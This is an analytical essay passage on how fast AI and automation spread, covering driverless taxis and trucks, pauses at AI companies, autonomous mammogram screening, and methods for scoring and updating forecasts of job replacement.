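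Waymo's safety record is encouraging. The company reported 201 collisions from July to September, down from 291 in the previous three months, although it drove 18 percent further. The regulator counts even slight contact, and people don't report most of their scrapes, so these figures can't show whether Waymo drives better than people. Insurance claims allow a fairer comparison. In 2024 researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo counted nine claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. They would have expected 78 and 26 from human drivers. This suggests that liability may be lower for driverless cars than for human drivers. However, Waymo took part in the study, and the roads it chooses to drive on may not be typical.

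Deaths are too rare to settle the question quickly. Waymo now adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so at that rate people would cause about 2.4 deaths over the 200 million miles Waymo drives in a year. If Waymo were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, its chance of getting through the year without a death would still be

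e^(−2.4) ≈ 9 percent

A clean year would be good evidence of safety but not proof, especially since city traffic is slower and less deadly than rural traffic.

Regulators and accidents have affected how fast the taxis spread. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Another vehicle had knocked her into the car's path. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. In August 2026 Waymo received permission to expand to 18 Californian counties; it had previously reported on five.

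Waymo also cut back its service without a ban, halting freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and resuming at the end of July. Weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 9 percent below June, then rose to 357,000 in September. Like the drive-through reversals, this was a setback in a growing business, but it ended much sooner.

Waymo's rides in September were 50 percent above those of a year earlier. On the scale used for the logistic curve, that is a growth rate of about 0.41, close to the 0.37 at which cars replaced horses. The planned increase in the fleet implies a rate of about 1.3, which would be extraordinary if Waymo sustained it. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. To meet that target, it would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks. Fast growth is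 also easier from a small base, and neither rate shows where the curve will level off.

Driverless trucks have made less progress. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the truck still drove itself. A long-haul truck costs a little over $2 a mile to run, and the driver accounts for about $1 of that, so the possible saving is large. American rules also limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest, which a machine doesn't need. But even if an employer and the state allow a truck to run without a driver, its manufacturer may object because it could share the blame for a crash.

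Driverless taxis now meet most of the six conditions in parts of America. Waymo collects the fare and pays no driver, so it gains from its own decision to do without one. Its cars take bookings through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, so they compete directly with human drivers for the same passengers. The main unknown for outsiders is whether each ride makes money after all costs.

### What a pause at an AI company shows

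AI companies can show some restraint despite competition, although Dafoe's account of rivalry would suggest they cannot. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and in November its leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development. Anthropic expects its figures on AI-led research to change if companies coordinate.

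A pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while without a law forcing it to, which counts against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. It doesn't show that a company could stop for years while its rivals carried on. The proposal for agreed limits suggests that OpenAI's leaders doubt this, because a company that thought it could slow down safely by itself would not need its rivals to agree.

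Agreed limits on AI would also face the problems that weakened the bans on landmines and biological weapons. They would be weak if one large developer refused to join, or if nobody could check whether the others were complying. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems and data, which would make violations easier to detect, though there is no agreement to enforce yet.

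Pausing or limiting AI training would do little to protect jobs from the machines that already exist, because displacement depends on how employers use them. If every company stopped training stronger models tomorrow, restaurants could still install ordering systems and clients could still replace freelancers. Prices might also keep falling as engineers found cheaper ways to run the same models.

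### Why AI could spread faster than earlier machines

Telephone companies had to build each automatic exchange, and farmers had to buy each tractor, but a company that has trained an AI model can copy it at almost no cost. Each copy still needs computing power to run. Stewart reports an estimate that the world could soon support nearly 2 billion AI agents, but that is an upper limit that assumes they all use cheap models.

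Copying also spreads mistakes. When one taxi driver handles a junction badly, other drivers don't start making the same mistake. If a software fault makes a driverless car handle it badly, every car with that software may do the same, and the company may have to stop the whole fleet from driving there.

AI can also improve after an employer adopts it. Owners of old machinery often keep it until it wears out, but a company that rents an AI model over the internet can switch to a better one without scrapping any equipment, if the new model works with its existing software. Waymo can send improved driving software to cars it already owns, though it can't add a new sensor that way.

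Rapid improvement also gives employers a reason to wait. Suppose reorganising an office around AI costs $2 million today but will cost $1 million next year, because better models will do more of the installation. If the change would save $600,000 a year, the company gains $400,000 by waiting a year. It should adopt now only if the delay would cost it more than $1 million, perhaps because it would also lose customers to a rival.

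A general-purpose AI model might solve the problem that held back AT&T, where automating the switchboard was worthwhile only if the linked work changed too. A system that could answer calls, write bills and update records would provide several of those changes at once, but it would have to do all of these tasks well. If ten linked tasks each go right 95 percent of the time and any failure spoils the result, the whole chain works only about 60 percent of the time.

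The most important difference may be that AI can help with its own installation, whereas a tractor could not help a farmer reorganize the farm. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, test it and draft instructions for the staff. This could reduce the switching cost that keeps small firms from adopting a machine that is profitable for large ones.

### The case for slow diffusion

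Narayanan and Kapoor still expect most of the economic effects of AI to take decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls AI a "normal" technology, meaning that people should not think of it as a separate, superintelligent species. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes AI as transformative but argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of progress in the models will.

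Safety is one reason they give. Their research, mentioned in the British magazine Prospect, looked at hospitals that tried using AI to predict medical conditions. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. A hospital that has read about such failures will want to run its own trial, which takes time however quickly engineers can produce the next model.

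The economist Gabriel Unger and Narayanan argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) against treating automation as inevitable. They say researchers could put more effort into systems that work with people, and that today's emphasis on replacing people comes partly from economic incentives and partly from the culture of computer science. Like Drago, they think people can influence which of these approaches becomes the better option.

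The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a good objection, because a new machine could spread slowly at first for familiar reasons and still behave quite differently later. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI's slow start in most offices, but any S-curve also starts slowly.

A stronger reply is that AI might speed up the organisational change itself. If the bottleneck is that people have to redesign the work, a machine that helps them redesign it can reduce the delay. AT&T's planners took two to three years to prepare each exchange, and much of that work was the kind of planning and record-keeping that AI agents are beginning to do.

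How much difference this makes depends on how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting for other people. Suppose a hospital needs two years to design and install a system, and three years for trials, approvals and negotiations with staff. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from five years to

2/10 + 3 = 3.2 years

Installation would be almost immediate, but the hospital's total delay would fall by only about a third. AI can prepare evidence for a regulator, but it cannot collect three years of patient results in three months. A bank whose delay was nearly all software work would save far more time.

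New companies might avoid the need to reorganise. Waymo built a new service and offered it to taxi customers, so it did not have to persuade a taxi firm to change how it worked. If AI spreads mainly through newcomers, existing organisations' reluctance to change will protect jobs only until those organisations lose their business. Newcomers can enter much more easily in taxis and freelance work, where customers can switch easily, than in hospitals and schools, where a newcomer needs buildings, licences and public trust before it can serve anyone.

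In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the "normal technology" view "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Such a break could make the comparison with past technologies fail. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

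This exception should be tested as strictly as the exceptions to the claim that cheaper machines always replace people. If its defenders recognised a break only after AI had displaced people quickly, no pace of change could count against their view. Measurements such as Anthropic's could help if outside evaluators confirm them and someone specifies beforehand what share of research AI would have to lead to count as a break. It is unclear whether 26 percent is close to that share, because humans supervised all the work Claude led.

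## Forecasting when and where autonomous AI will be deployed

Forecasters who ask "Will AI replace people?" may never learn whether they were right, because people can keep disagreeing about what counts as replacement. To ask a question that can be scored, forecasters have to specify the task, the place, the share of the work, the date and the amount of human supervision.

Breast screening is a good subject for such a forecast. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first EU clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms (breast X-rays) without review by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images. All remaining mammograms still go to at least one radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Forecasters could ask whether, by the end of 2036, AI will report at least half of Germany's screening mammograms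 without a radiologist reading them.

Forecasters also have to specify whether AI's share of the work means its share of cases or of working time. European screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, and Vara says about 97 percent turn out normal. Suppose AI clears 60 easy mammograms out of every 100. Each reading of an easy mammogram takes half a minute, while each reading of the other 40 takes two minutes (both times are invented). Radiologists used to spend 60 minutes on the easy mammograms and 160 on the rest, so clearing 60 percent of the mammograms saves 60 minutes out of 220, or 27 percent of their reading time.

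Forecasting questions also need to define supervision carefully, because a doctor's signature on a report doesn't show how closely the doctor looked. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2004 trial in which specialists using a simple computer aid found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while another group found 68 percent without it. Many in the first group seemed to relax when the computer marked nothing. A question about supervision could therefore limit human review time, for example to ten seconds per mammogram.

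A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.29 scores 0.08 if the event doesn't happen and 0.50 if it does, while someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. It takes dozens of forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

### From full cost to a probability

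The forecaster starts with the AI's price, its errors and the work it adds for people. For the mammograms, the errors include missed cancers and healthy women sent for further tests. AI that only assists a doctor can add work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of the findings are real. An AI that reports normal mammograms without a doctor avoids that extra work, though somebody still has to monitor the system as a whole.

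The next step is to identify who gains from the machine and who can refuse it. A public screening programme that pays for the readings would keep the saving, but an American hospital might not. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that dropped the radiologist would save the wages but lose the fee. Social media companies face no such obstacle when they remove harmful posts, and Mousa reports that machines make 94 percent of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram.

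The forecaster then chooses a reference class of past cases, preferably before looking at how they turned out. One useful case is computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for a doctor to check. American regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms, so it passed the halfway mark in under 12 years. But it replaced nobody, and Medicare paid doctors $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it. Automatic telephone exchanges, which did replace people, took about 19 years to reach half of AT&T's telephones.

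The lag follows from the reference class and the machine's present share. On the logistic curve, going from 1 percent of the work to 50 percent takes

ln(99)/b ≈ 4.6/b years

To grow from 1% to 50% of the market in ten years, AI would need a logistic growth rate of 0.46 per year, which is faster than cars replaced horses. At 0.11, the average rate in Grubler's study, the same growth would take about 42 years. But the logistic curve assumes that many buyers decide separately. If one national body chooses for every clinic, half the market could switch in a year.

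A public screening programme has no competitors to lose patients to, which suggests a longer lag before it deploys autonomous AI. A shortage of radiologists suggests a shorter lag, because a programme that can't find enough of them must use AI or make women wait. EU clearance lets Vara sell its system, but a government could still require a human to read the mammograms.

The table turns these judgements into numbers for the German question. The numbers are assumptions, chosen to show the method.

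| Question | Chance, if every earlier answer is yes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be cheaper at full cost by the end of 2036? | 0.8 | Radiologists are scarce, but the cost of missed cancers is uncertain |
| Will whoever decides gain from it? | 0.9 | The programme pays for the readings |
| Will it be legal? | 0.8 | The EU has cleared one system, but national rules could change |
| Will AI report half of the mammograms within the ten years? | 0.5 | A central decision could be quick, but most technologies take longer |

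The chance that all four answers are yes is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.29

The last figure is the least certain. At 0.3 the answer falls to 0.17, and at 0.7 it rises to 0.40, so the forecaster should probably spend more time estimating the lag than the price of the software.

### Why long chains give low answers

Each figure has to be conditional on the ones before it. The last one should be the chance that AI reports half the mammograms if it is cheaper, legal and profitable for whoever decides whether to use it. If the forecaster instead estimated the overall chance that AI will report half the mammograms by 2036, the answer would be about 0.29, which already allows for problems with cost and law. Multiplying that by the other three figures gives 0.17, which counts the same problems twice.

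The conditions also affect each other. A government is more likely to permit a machine that has proved cheap and accurate, so a forecaster who has assumed that AI is cheaper should give a higher chance that it is legal. If AI becomes cheaper only in 2035, it has a year left to reach half the market, and the forecaster has to allow for that possibility in the last figure.

Adding more steps makes these errors worse, because a little too much caution at every step can make a likely event look unlikely. If each of ten steps has a true probability of 0.97, the event's probability is 0.74. Few people feel sure enough to write 0.97 ten times, and a forecaster who writes 0.9 for each step gets 0.35.

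A chain of conditions also leaves out other routes to the same result. Computer-aided detection, for example, spread without being proven worthwhile. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics using the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer, and Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018. Suppose that if at least one of the first three conditions fails, AI still has a 10 percent chance of reaching half the German mammograms. The probability of such a failure is about 0.42, so this adds about 0.04 and raises the forecast to 0.33.

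A chain of four or five steps is usually enough. The forecaster can then check the result against a direct estimate, based on how often similar machines have spread that fast, and look for a mistake if the two are far apart.

### Radiologists after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten (quoted more fully in The New Republic). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training.

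Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Mousa adds that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year.

Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75 percent of British radiology departments used it in 2025. But AI had not reduced radiologists' workloads overall, and Britain was still 2,300 radiologists short.

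Hinton was partly right about capability. By 2017 an AI model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect only one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital.

The advice to stop training people went wrong mainly because reading scans is only part of the job and because demand grew. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The number of cases then rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Suppose AI had halved the time spent on interpretation, cutting the work per case by 18 percent. The total would still have been

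0.82 × 1.25 ≈ 1.03

times what it was before, if the rest of the work grew with the number of cases. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend much more of their day reading scans than those in the 2012 study, so AI could displace them sooner.

Cheaper scans may increase demand. Around the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and radiologists at Vancouver General became 98 percent more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, use of imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60 percent.

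Law and liability blocked full automation too. American regulators set stricter requirements for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. The AuntMinnie article disputes this. If Katz is right, the law now protects these jobs more than the limits of the technology do, and a change in payment rules could have a large effect.

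Hinton has since said his prediction concerned only image analysis. That is a reasonable reading of his claim about AI, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### The 47 percent estimate

Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 percent of American employment was at risk from computers. They and a group of AI researchers first judged whether computers could do all the work of each of 70 occupations. They then fitted a statistical model relating those judgements to nine skills, such as manual dexterity and originality, and used it to estimate the probability that computers could do the work of each of 702 occupations.

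*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the researchers had marked 37 of the 70 occupations as at risk. Of the occupations among the 70 that the model labelled as at risk, the researchers had marked 94 percent the same way. This shows only that the model could reproduce the researchers' opinions, which nobody could yet check against what happened to the jobs.

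Frey and Osborne's estimate became famous as a forecast of job losses, but its original wording was much weaker. Slides from the research project Technequality quote them as saying that the jobs were "potentially automatable" over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". *Oops* (2022), from the American think tank ITIF, treats the estimate as a prediction that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of jobs within 20 years, and points out that this had not happened after nine. Coelli and Borland (2019) had already called the predictions inaccurate after six years.

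Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, so they did not ask whether the machines would be cheaper, who would gain, what the law would allow or how long adoption would take. Most of the error came from readers who ignored those questions. Frey and Osborne probably also overestimated what machines could do, because they treated everyone in an occupation as if they did the same work. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) cites a German study that looked at the tasks in each occupation and put only 15 percent of workers in high-risk jobs, although differences between Germany and the United States may explain some of the gap between the two estimates.

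It is too early to judge the capability estimate, because its two decades run from 2013 to 2033 and AI can already do far more than it could when the first critics wrote. Frey and Osborne reassessed their work ten years later, and Meyer (2023) takes its title, *Generative AI is not yet an automation technology*, from their verdict.

Writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022, Handel listed the occupations that writers on automation most often name as vulnerable and checked their employment since 1999. He found little support for the idea that job losses in these occupations were generally accelerating. The Bureau's latest projections are also modest. It expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 3.9 percent, or about 762,000 jobs, between 2024 and 2034. Frey and Osborne argue that such projections lag behind technology. Anyone can check the Bureau's projection against actual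 employment in 2034.

### Driverless cars came late, then early

In the late 2010s, car and technology executives often predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Brooks (2026) lists 20 of these forecasts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. The executives mainly underestimated how hard it would be for cars to drive without any human help. Regulation mattered less, since Waymo and Zoox, the companies now furthest ahead in America, had long been able to satisfy regulators.

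One of the dated forecasts Brooks made on 1 January 2018 proved too slow. He predicted that it would be at least 2032 before any major American city had a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one.

Brooks does not count the forecast as a failure, because people in a control room still help the cars. That is fair if "driverless" means without any human help. But judged by how much of the driving the machine does, the forecast was wrong by at least seven years. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the cars were believed to need help every few miles, whereas the Californian figures for July to September show help about once every 206 miles.

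Brooks underestimated what the cars could do. Waymo could also deploy them before they handled every case alone, because staff could tell a car where to go when a street was blocked. A forecaster who assumes that a machine must do the whole task alone before it replaces workers may therefore give too late a date for the loss of most of the jobs.

Even Brooks's more recent expectations look cautious. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten American cities by the end of the year, and by October it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas. But his forecast that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest cities before 2028 still looks likely to be right.

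These misses in both directions are a reason to give a range of dates. A forecast such as "a 10 percent chance by 2029, 50 percent by 2035 and 80 percent by 2045" shows how unsure the forecaster is, and people can start scoring it in 2029.

### Signs that should move a forecast

New evidence should change a forecast by an amount that depends on how surprising it would be if the forecast were wrong. The usual method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.29 is odds of about 0.41. If some sign is three times as likely to appear when AI is on course to reach half the mammograms as when it isn't, the new odds are

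0.41 × 3 ≈ 1.2

which is a probability of 0.55. A sign that is only half as likely to appear when AI is on course would cut the odds to about 0.2 and the probability to 0.17. The forecaster must not count the same news twice. Vara's clearance, for instance, is already part of the 0.8 for legality.

For radiology, the strongest reason to raise the forecast would be a large insurer agreeing to pay for scans that no doctor has read. Other reasons would be malpractice insurers dropping their exclusions for AI and more suppliers accepting liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics already does this for IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The company compensates clinics for the software's errors if the clinics have followed the instructions.

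Results from ordinary clinics should affect the forecast more than a company's own tests. Constantin notes that Vara's best-known study tested a different use of its AI from the one that was cleared. The forecast should rise if several screening programmes use the autonomous version and miss no more cancers than before, and fall if accuracy drops whenever the system moves to a new hospital or make of scanner.

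Brooks expects that the amount of human help driverless taxis need will determine whether they make money. Forecasters should consider how much help the cars need on the worst days as well as on average. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, stationary cars blocked junctions and the company paused the service. If a company has to keep enough staff for days like that, its full cost is higher than the average need for help suggests. If a similar power cut caused no backlog, that would be a good reason to raise a forecast for driverless taxis.

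If AI is widely used but saves no human work, that is a reason to lower the probability that it will soon replace people. The Royal College of Radiologists surveys every British radiology department each year, so anyone can watch for this in radiology. If nearly all departments use AI by 2030 and radiologists still spend as long on each scan, most departments will have bought a tool for radiologists rather than a replacement, and forecasts that AI will soon replace them should be lowered.
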